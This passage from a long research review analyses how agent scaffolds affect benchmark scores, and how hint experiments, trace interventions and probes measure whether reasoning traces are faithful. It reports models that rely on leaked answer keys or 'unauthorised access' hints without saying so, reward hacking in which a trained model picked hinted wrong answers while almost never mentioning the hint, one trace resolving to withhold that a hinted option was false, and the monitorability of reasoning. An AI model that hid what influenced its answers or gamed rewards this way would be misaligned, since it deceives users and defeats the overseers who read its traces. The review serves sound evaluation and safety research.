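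| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's scores differ by as much as 0.267 between scaffolds, and the ranking of the models changes too. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in the Act scaffold and comes last in ReAct. But each task is worth 0.067, so a difference of 0.267 is only four tasks. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run with the same settings, including a temperature of zero, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed now succeeded.

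Simply rerunning the same scaffold could therefore produce a difference half as large as the largest scaffold effect. The researchers compared each model's best and worst scaffolds task by task and found no statistically significant differences. They present the figures only as estimates.

The evidence against ReAct is slightly stronger when the results for all three models are combined. The tool-calling scaffold succeeded 15 times where ReAct failed, and ReAct succeeded 5 times where the tool-calling scaffold failed. If these 20 outcomes were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because the models attempted the same 15 tasks. This pair was also singled out after looking at all four scaffolds, which makes it more likely that the difference is due to chance. ReAct is probably worse here, but the size of the effect is very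 uncertain, and the changes in ranking could easily be luck.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A scaffold that added 10 points to every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged. Rankings change when a scaffold suits some models better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how often this happens on existing leaderboards, mainly using 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds.

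They split the variation in results into parts. Let M be the variance between models after averaging over scaffolds, and let S be the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds. T is the variance due to some models suiting some tasks, and E is what remains. For two scaffolds chosen at random and run on the same n tasks, the inter-scaffold reliability is

ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n).

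A value of 1 means that the models rank in the same order with both scaffolds, and a value near 0 means that the two rankings are almost unrelated. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results.

Adding tasks hardly improves the reliability of a model ranking when S is large. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability with k scaffolds can't exceed M / (M + S/k). If S is twice M, that limit is 0.33 with one scaffold, 0.50 with two and 0.80 with eight. Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would add less than 0.1 to reliability on the leaderboard's benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

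The same leaderboards rank complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. A company can trust the order when choosing which of the tested systems to buy, but a researcher often can't rely on it to tell which model is better.

The exact values are much less certain than the general result. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, very few for estimating how scaffolds vary, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Some scaffolds were built for one benchmark, while a general-purpose scaffold ran on eight, and the estimates may partly reflect how poorly the general-purpose scaffold suits some models. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, which found that rank order stayed stable even when scores shifted.

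Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further than Hardy and colleagues, arguing that for long tasks and similarly capable models, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons.

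Both figures are less impressive than they sound. The researchers chose three models with similar scores and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to fully equipped, so the design largely guaranteed a high ratio. Three equally good models with random differences in score would produce 4.5 reversals on average, and these models were never more than 5 points apart in the same scaffold. The useful result is that every model gained between 8.5 and 13 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one, more than the gap between any two models in the same scaffold.

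### Elicitation gaps in published results

Some of the largest reported gaps come from coding benchmarks. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite Holistic Agent Leaderboard scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 68% in a scaffold designed for software tasks and 34% in a general-purpose one. The leaderboard scores are based on only 50 tasks, but a 34-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

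Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite a leaderboard published by the company Morph, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro and found it flawed. It had already said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because some tests rejected correct solutions. Scores on a flawed benchmark can still show that the scaffold matters, but they are a poor guide to how much real ability better elicitation brings out.

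Scaffolds don't always have a large effect. Starace cites an experiment by Gringras (2026) with 62,808 evaluations of six frontier models on safety benchmarks. Scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

Testers rarely put equal effort into every model. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest, according to Starace. METR treats its published results as lower bounds. If tuning helped those two models, part of their lead over the others reflects the extra work.

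Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) use the term "elicitation gap" more broadly, to mean how far published research lags behind the best available models and conditions. Starace reports their main result, from an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of evaluation. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced about 14 points a year, so the gap is roughly nine months of progress.

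That figure measures something different from the gaps in Starace's own experiment, which compared scores for one model. Researchers could elicit an old model perfectly and still report results far behind the frontier. But in both cases, readers can mistake a low score for evidence that "language models" can't do a task.

### The case for disclosure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a "Harness Card". The card would list the execution environment, step limits, tools, context handling, retry rules, logs, permissions and any output checks. For comparing models, they accept either running every model in one fixed scaffold or running several models in each of several scaffolds, with at least two of each.

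One objection is that a common scaffold would be a simpler solution. It would make comparisons fairer, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues partly agree, but any fixed scaffold suits some models better than others, as the results for GAIA suggest. Another objection is that better models will eventually manage their own context and recover from their own errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reply that developers have kept redesigning scaffolds as models improved, which is a fair description of current practice. They also argue that no better model can make up for missing feedback, but this is too strong, since on ComtradeBench the best models handled retries and duplicates perfectly without the scaffold's help.

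Disclosure takes little effort and makes results easier to reproduce, but it can't separate the contributions of model and scaffold. A reader who sees two different cards can tell that the comparison is unfair, but not by how much. ARC Prize labelled both of Astra's scores, but news reports still compared 99.9% with 7.8%. Running at least one alternative scaffold, as Starace suggests, takes more work but gives a first estimate of how much the score depends on the scaffold.

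### What a score can be said to measure

Most agent scores measure one model in one scaffold. Such a score is useful to someone who plans to use that combination, and a tester can report it without further experiments. "Opus 4.7 scored 56% on GAIA Level 2 with ReAct" is a sound statement if the tester ran enough questions and attempts. Shortening it to "Opus 4.7 scored 56%" would hide that the same model reached at least 70% in another scaffold.

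Zhang, Motaali and colleagues set two conditions for a claim about the model itself. The model has to make the decisions the benchmark is meant to test, and the scorer has to check whether the work is correct. The original ComtradeBench met neither condition, because its scaffold made those decisions and its scorer gave invented records the same mark as real ones. Given Hardy and colleagues' results, a ranking of models should also hold across several scaffolds.

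A score can also be the best result anyone has found so far, such as Astra's 99.9%. Such a score is useful for judging whether a model can do something at all, including something dangerous, because it shows that at least one setup works. Comparing it with another model's score is fair only if testers put similar effort into both, and they would have to report that effort along with the scaffold.

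## Hint experiments on what reasoning traces leave out

A model can copy its answer from a key and never mention the key in its trace, as in the greatest common divisor example. To find out how often models do this, researchers deliberately plant a key or some other hint.

### How the experiment works

The experimenter asks the model each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is present, the experimenter assumes that the hint caused the change. A judge, usually another language model, then checks the reasoning trace from the hinted run for a statement that the hint influenced the answer.

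*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives a formal definition of the resulting score. Let h be the hinted answer, a₀ the answer without the hint and a₁ the answer with it. Then

F is the fraction of explanations that credit the hint, counting only cases where the model's answer without the hint (a₀) differs from the hinted answer (h) and its answer with the hint (a₁) matches h.

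Questions on which the model ignores the hint don't count. Researchers usually call F "faithfulness", although it covers only one way a trace can be unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before reasoning models existed. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. One such feature was a set of worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The features changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written explanations.

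*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on this literature, treats the result as evidence against a simple picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. The written reasoning may still have affected the answer, since a hint can lead the model to write a one-sided argument for the hinted option and then follow it. To tell whether a hint worked through the reasoning or bypassed it, researchers have to edit the trace.

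### Correcting for chance

Models change some answers between identical runs, so some switches to the hinted option happen by chance, and a trace that doesn't mention the hint is then accurate. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, corrects for this by estimating the rate of chance switches from switches to options that weren't hinted at. The estimate assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across all the options.

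Imagine 1,000 four-option questions on which the model's plain answer is never the hinted one. With the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 60 move to one of the two remaining options. Those 60 amount to 30 per option, so about 30 of the 200 switches to the hint were probably chance too, and the hint caused the other 170. If 50 traces credit the hint, the raw rate is 50/200 = 25% and the corrected rate is 50/170 ≈ 29%. In general, if p is the share of answers that move to the hint, q the share that move to another option and n the number of options, the corrected rate is

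F / (1 − q / ((n − 2)p)).

The correction is small for a strong hint, but it can account for most of the corrected rate when the hint is weak. Suppose that only 40 answers move to the hint and 5 traces credit it. The raw rate is 5/40 = 12.5%. Subtracting 30 chance switches from the 40 raises the rate to 5/10 = 50%. If 70 answers had moved to the other options instead of 60, there would be 35 chance switches to subtract, and the corrected rate would be 5/5 = 100%.

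The assumption that random answer changes land evenly across the other options also fails when the hint is correct. For example, a model might get a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always choose the same wrong option. If its answer without the hint was wrong and it then ignores a correct hint, it still switches to the hinted answer 60% of the time. It never switches to the third or fourth option, so the correction removes nothing, and all the traces with a switch count as unfaithful. This matters for the Anthropic study, which mixed correct and incorrect hints.

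### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

The study used six kinds of hint: an opinion about the answer, a claim that the model had already chosen it, a visual pattern that marked it, metadata that listed it, a glimpse of the grading code, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

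The researchers thought that training a model to rely more on its trace might make it disclose its use of hints more often. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct results. The disclosure rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

Another experiment studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing the task as intended. The researchers planted hints to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing them. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions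 the hint.

Anyone relying on these traces would have missed nearly all the cheating. But the training also removed any need to reason, because the hinted answer earned the reward on every question. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence about a model that has to work out how to cheat. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for the whole study, whose tasks weren't hard enough to require written reasoning.

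### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 300 questions from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. For each question, all six kinds of hint pointed to the same wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with the five text-based kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified 69.7% of the traces in these cases as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

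R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests three reasons. The new hints were more explicit (the unauthorised-access hint included an instruction to use the information), the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the new judge may have accepted more kinds of admission. All three are plausible, but the study can't show how much each contributed. With a difference this large, neither figure is a good estimate of how open R1 is in general.

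Young also concludes that training methods matter more than model size. Size alone explained about 7% of the variation between models, and the two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. But the models also differed in architecture and training data, so this comparison of 12 models can't establish that training methods caused the differences.

Young's definition of an influenced case has no correction for chance. The sixth kind of hint, which added no text and only reordered the options so that the target came first, gives a rough idea of the effect. Answers moved to the target in 186 of about 5,976 runs. The hint that referred to the model's supposed earlier answer produced 650 switches, and the judge counted 35.5% of them as acknowledged. If 186 of those switches had nothing to do with the hint, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50%. This estimate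 is crude because reordering can itself change answers, but chance may explain part of the low rate for this hint, which is the lowest of the five. Chance matters much less for the unauthorised-access hint, which produced 3,232 switches.

Whether a hint is helpful also seems to affect whether a model acknowledges it. Young cites Cornish and Rogers (2025), who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. R1 may have solved some puzzles without using the helpful hints, in which case there was no hint use to acknowledge.

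### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

The same data allowed a comparison between traces and the answers that users see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases:

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
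| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 93.0% of traces contained a keyword, but none of its 819 answers did. R1 was much less likely to have the keyword only in the trace, which happened in 23.7% of its cases.

Young calls the pattern suppression, which is too strong for most of these cases. In the more than 60 he read, the most common answer was a single letter. The prompt had asked the model to select exactly one option, so a bare letter is an ordinary reply that leaves out all the reasoning, including the hint. For a user who sees only the answer, the effect is the same as suppression, but it isn't evidence that the model was hiding anything.

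A few cases are harder to excuse. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar encourages bacteria to grow, which supported option B. In its answer, it argued for the hinted option, D, with a new claim that diabetes dilutes the urine and so prevents mineral deposits. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace that it would not tell the user that the hinted option was false. Young gives no count of such cases, so we can't tell how often they occur.

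The keyword search is also unreliable because it misses paraphrases, as Young points out, and counts ordinary words. The list for the earlier-answer hint includes "consistent", and the list for metadata includes "source". A trace that uses either word while discussing the question would count as acknowledging the hint. Long traces have more chances to match by accident than short answers do.

### Prompts that demand disclosure

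*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether models mention hints more often when asked to report them. The experiment covered 11 models in December 2025, again with hints that always pointed to wrong answers. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. Adding a note that someone was monitoring the reasoning changed this to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the prompt instructed the model to check for hints and state whether it would follow them, 100% of responses mentioned the hint.

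In a control experiment, the prompt contained the same instruction but no hint, and 68.2% of 220 responses still counted as reporting one. Mehta concludes that models claim to see hints whether or not they exist. But the scoring program counted any response that contained a word such as "hint", "notice" or "metadata". A truthful answer to the instruction, such as "I notice no hints", would therefore count as a false report. The real rate of false reports could be much lower, and the same flaw makes the 100% figure uninformative.

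The evidence that the instruction hurts performance is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the word list. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The prompts did not necessarily get the same questions, which may explain some of the change. But telling a model to decide whether to follow a hint also draws attention to the hint, and seems to have made some models more likely to follow it.

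Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed any hints, and under the ordinary prompt the models answered yes 99.4% of the time. He takes this as proof that they had deliberately kept quiet. But the question is leading, and the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed it when asked. Mehta lists the leading question among the study's limitations but doesn't mention it in the conclusion.

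### What the scoring rule does to the rate

Mehta's 20.7% and Young's 69.7% have different denominators, so they don't necessarily conflict. Mehta counted every trial, including the many in which the model ignored the hint. In one of his examples, a metadata tag gives "General Development Plan" as the meaning of GDP, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers correctly without mentioning the tag. Mehta counted this as a failure to report the hint, although the hint had not influenced the answer.

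Suppose a model is given 1,000 hinted questions. It follows the hint on 200 of them, mentions it in 160 of those traces, and admits relying on it in 120. It also mentions the hint in 40 of the 800 cases where it doesn't follow it. The same traces give a rate of 60% if the judge requires admitted reliance, 80% if a mention is enough, and 20% if the researcher counts mentions over all 1,000 trials.

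Counting all trials is reasonable for some purposes. For example, someone who wants a monitor to flag every suspicious prompt may want the model to mention a leaked key even when it doesn't use it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, by Meek and colleagues, therefore also scores cases where the model keeps its correct answer, 67–76% of the total. Many models failed to mention the cue in these cases too. This result shows how much a model writes down, and researchers should report it separately from the rate for hints that changed the answer.

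Results also depend on how the traces are judged. Young scored the same cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any trace with a matching phrase and sent the rest to a panel of three models that applied the stricter test.

| Hint | Sonnet judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
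| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion is the most often acknowledged hint when mentions are counted, but the second least often acknowledged when a judge decides whether the argument depended on the hint. Traces almost always mention the professor, but in nearly half of them the judge did not find that the argument depended on the professor's view. Young's finding that models acknowledge social pressure least often therefore depends on using the stricter test.

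The models' rankings are only roughly stable across the two methods, although Young says that relative rankings stay stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the phrase search and seventh with the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. The rank correlation is about 0.67. A buyer looking for the model with the most open traces could choose a different one depending on the method.

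The panel also saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, and the median trace was longer than that for most of these models. In one trace that Young quotes, the model works through an anatomy question correctly before deferring to the answer key, writing "But the answer key says C... I'll go with C." A panel member that read only the first part of a long trace like this would have missed the admission.

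Even a perfect judge could not settle whether an incomplete trace is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an incomplete trace need not be unfaithful, and adds that a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. Omissions still matter to someone who reads traces to catch misconduct, because a trace may leave out the model's use of a leaked answer key.

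A model can also get a perfect score without writing better traces. The method in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* wraps the model in software that removes any hint the explanation doesn't credit and runs the question again. The answer goes back to what it was without the hint, so the case no longer counts as influenced. The only influenced cases left are those that credit the hint, so the score is 1. Users benefit because no answer depends on an undisclosed hint, but the score no longer measures how informative the traces are.

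### Hints that need no reasoning

The main objection to these experiments is that the hints are too easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can copy the letter in a single forward pass without writing any steps, so it doesn't have to mention the hint in its trace. This may also be why the models in the Anthropic study were less open about the hints on harder questions. Harder questions take more reasoning to solve, but copying the hint takes no more than before, so the hint is more useful and still just as easy to leave out.

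METR tested the objection with clues that models could use only by reasoning about them. For example, a prompt might give the position of option C as the result of a twenty-step calculation instead of naming the option. A model that can't do the calculation in a single pass has to write out at least some of the steps, where a reader can see them. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model used a clue this demanding, its trace "almost always" contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so.

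Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025, using three settings. According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a post about follow-up work at METR, they found that a model's chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

These results are compatible with the low rates in the Anthropic study because they concern different tasks and a different measure. Chen and colleagues checked whether the trace stated that the model had relied on the hint. METR checked whether a monitor could tell that the model was using it, which is monitorability as defined earlier. A trace that works through a calculation without stating its source would fail the first test but could pass the second.

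The objection is convincing for complicated schemes. If a model has to plan many steps to sabotage a program without getting caught, it probably has to write some of the plan down. The objection doesn't apply to influences that are simple to act on, such as a user's opinion, a leaked answer or a preference for a particular supplier. Hint experiments remain good evidence that a trace can omit those.

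The boundary between the two kinds of task also depends on the model. A calculation that one model has to write out in steps may be easy for a stronger one to do in a single pass. Researchers can check whether a model needs the written steps by turning its reasoning off, asking it to use the clue, and seeing whether it fails. Outsiders can't run this check on models that always reason.

### Testing the measures against known answers

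Researchers have also proposed many general measures of faithfulness, meant for traces without a planted hint. Testing such a measure requires traces whose faithfulness is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) created them by editing the knowledge stored in a model. These edits produce pairs of explanations, one that fits what the edited model relies on and one that doesn't, and a good measure should rate the first as more faithful.

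Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which the answer reveals which intermediate steps the model must have gone through. This let them label whole traces and individual steps automatically. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled traces from 10 models on 13 tasks.

Part of BonaFide uses misleading hints. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tests a new detection method on this part and explains that it includes only traces whose final answer follows the hint. The questions come from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, and from two harder collections, one of them on medical diagnosis. When a factual question has no list of options, a model is very unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance, so that answer is strong evidence that the model used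 the hint, much stronger than a changed answer on a multiple-choice question with four options.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored each faithfulness measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faithful trace above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and most of the measures scored close to that and did worse on longer traces. The best one for whole traces reached 0.70, and a different one reached 0.59 for individual steps. Neither worked well in the other's setting, and both required a lot of computation.

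Reporting accuracy instead of AUROC would have made weak measures look better. In the hint cases that *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* uses, 889 of the 1,016 traces are unfaithful, so a program that called every trace unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

BonaFide's labels are most reliable when the hint must have played a part. They don't show how to classify a trace when the hint only made the model slightly more confident. Most existing measures can barely classify even the first kind of case, which is easier, so a high score on one of these measures is little reason to trust a trace.

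## Interventions and internal measurements on reasoning traces

Hint experiments can show that a trace leaves out something that influenced the answer, but not whether the model used the rest of the trace. The model may compute the answer from the trace (prompt → trace → answer), or directly from the prompt, in which case the trace makes no difference (prompt → answer). It can also do both, because a transformer has access to every token in the prompt and the trace when it produces its answer.

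To find out which route matters, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes. They also measure the model's internal states to see how early the answer is available.

### Sufficient and necessary traces

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require a faithful trace to be sufficient, necessary and complete. A trace is sufficient if someone who sees only the trace can predict the answer. They measure this by the entropy of the answer A given the trace C,

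H(A | C) = −Σ p(a | C) log₂ p(a | C),

which is low when the reader is nearly certain. Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 again, with the options 7, 14, 21 and 33. From the three divisions alone, a reader might give 21 a probability of 97% and each other option 1%, an entropy of 0.24 bits. If the trace contained only a promise to use the standard method, all four options would be equally likely and the entropy would be 2 bits.

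A trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer. Suppose a model answers 21 in 98 of 100 runs with its own working. If an experimenter replaces the working with dots and the model answers 21 in only 30 of 100 runs, the working was necessary. If the model still answers 21 in 97 runs, it can do without the working, even though a reader could predict the answer from the divisions in it.

A trace C is complete if a reader who knows it could not predict the answer A any better by also seeing the prompt P. This means I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) should be close to zero. A trace fails this test if it derives 21 but the model answers 33 because the prompt contains a wrong answer key. If the key is correct, the trace passes even if the model copied the key, because a reader could already predict 21 from the divisions in the trace.

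### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four interventions before reasoning models existed. In its illustration, the model is asked for 5! and writes "5! = 1x2x3x4x5", then that this equals 120.

| Intervention | In the example | What an unchanged answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Keep the first line and ask for the answer | The model didn't need the later steps |
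| Insert an error | Change 120 to 100 and let the model continue | The model ignored the step or corrected it |
| Paraphrase | Write "times" instead of "x" | The exact wording didn't matter |
| Replace with filler | Put dots in place of the whole trace | The model could do without the content |

According to *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of the work, answers were most sensitive to changes in the trace on AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of reasoning problems, and least sensitive on ARC and OpenBookQA, which mainly test knowledge. Filler did not give the same benefit as written reasoning, so the extra forward passes alone can't explain it.

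Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to test whether the exact wording of a trace carries hidden information. If it does, rewording the first half of the trace should remove that information and force the model to start again. They found no clear sign of this.

They also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. But a model's accuracy affects the results of these tests. Suppose one model gets 95% of questions right without a trace and 97% with one, while a weaker model gets 30% and 90%. The stronger model will nearly always give the same answer both ways, so the test rates it as less faithful, even if both models follow their traces closely when they have them. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes this problem.

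If the answer stays the same after the trace is removed, the model can reach that answer without the trace, but it may still have used the trace when it was there. Combining two interventions helps test this. If replacing the trace with dots leaves the answer at 21 but inserting an error changes it to 1, the model can reach 21 without its written working but still follows that working when it is present.

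*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies the filler test to traces that don't mention a hint the model followed. It replaces the entire trace with a single "..." and gives a score of

F = 1 if the answer changes, and 0 if it stays the same.

A score of 1 suggests that the trace played a part in the answer even though it didn't mention the hint, but with one run per question, some changes will be due to chance. A score of 0 is hard to interpret because the hint is still in the prompt and the model can copy it.

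### Measuring both routes inside a model

Jia and colleagues also measured the two routes directly in open models. They blocked the answer's access to either the prompt or the trace, and compared the resulting answer probabilities q with the normal ones p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A large divergence after blocking the trace should mean that the model relied on the trace.

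They also calculated gₜ, the sensitivity of the answer to a small change in the model's representation of token t. Adding these values up gives the share of the sensitivity that comes from each part of the text:

prompt share = Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over all tokens,
trace share = Σ gₜ over the trace / Σ gₜ over all tokens.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues used GPQA questions on which a hint had changed the answer of Qwen3-8B or a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They used language models to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces did, compared with 54.3% of the distilled model's. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and both sensitivity shares. It scored as less faithful on the divergence after blocking the trace, and they conclude that this measure is unreliable on its own.

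This check is weak. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The two shares are also nearly one measurement, since they and the answer's own share add up to 1. A longer trace has more tokens to add up, so its share can be larger even if the model doesn't rely on it more.

Divergence is also a problematic measure when a model is almost certain of its answer. If blocking the prompt lowers the answer's probability from nearly 1 to 0.001, the divergence is about 6.9. If the probability falls to 0.00001 instead, the divergence is about 11.5, although the model would almost never give that answer in either case.

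Their training experiments included a more direct test. They trained a small Gemma 3 model on arithmetic questions with a professor's guess in the prompt, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. The researchers then altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace. As ordinary training went on, altering the prompt came to shift the answer more than altering the trace.

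In one alternative training method, only the trace tokens contributed directly to weight updates. With this method, the trace mattered roughly as much as the prompt or more, and the model mentioned the guess far more often. In a code-repair task, models trained this way still cheated, but the cheating became visible in their traces. The same architecture can therefore use either route, depending on its training. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters.

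### Answers that probes can read early

Researchers can also measure when the answer becomes available inside the model by training a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations (the numbers its layers produce for each token). In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the activations up to a given point in the trace. Probes that used a single token's activations did little better than guessing, so the team used probes that combine the activations of many tokens.

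They compared the probes with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the trace at the same point and made the model choose an option. They also gave the partial trace to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reported the answer the model had settled on, or "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. In one example, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before the trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer it already has. On GPQA Diamond, all the methods started near chance and improved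 gradually.

The researchers summarise the contrast by how much the probe's rate of improvement along the trace differs from the monitor's:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means that the two improved at the same rate, not that they were equally accurate. A probe with a constant lead would also score zero, and on GPQA the probes were still somewhat ahead. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA value is about half its MMLU value.

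Some delay in the monitor's reports is unavoidable, because a writer who gives the arguments before the conclusion knows the conclusion before the reader does. The delay makes the trace a poor guide to when the model settled on its answer, but it doesn't show that the arguments are false or that the model is hiding anything.

### Recall questions and multi-step problems

MMLU mostly tests recall, so a model can often find the answer in a single pass. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, compared such questions with problems that require many dependent steps. They trained probes on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks.

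In the parity task, the model must determine whether a given digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. Each occurrence flips the answer, so a count that stops one digit short gives no clue to the result. The probes found no sign that the model had worked out the answer before counting, although it could have, since the whole list is in the prompt. Before the model had counted the last digit, the probes gave the right answer a probability of 0.49 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. Right after the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

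A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing, because a better probe might find it. But without written reasoning, the models also did little better than guessing on parity, which makes it much more likely that the answer was missing.

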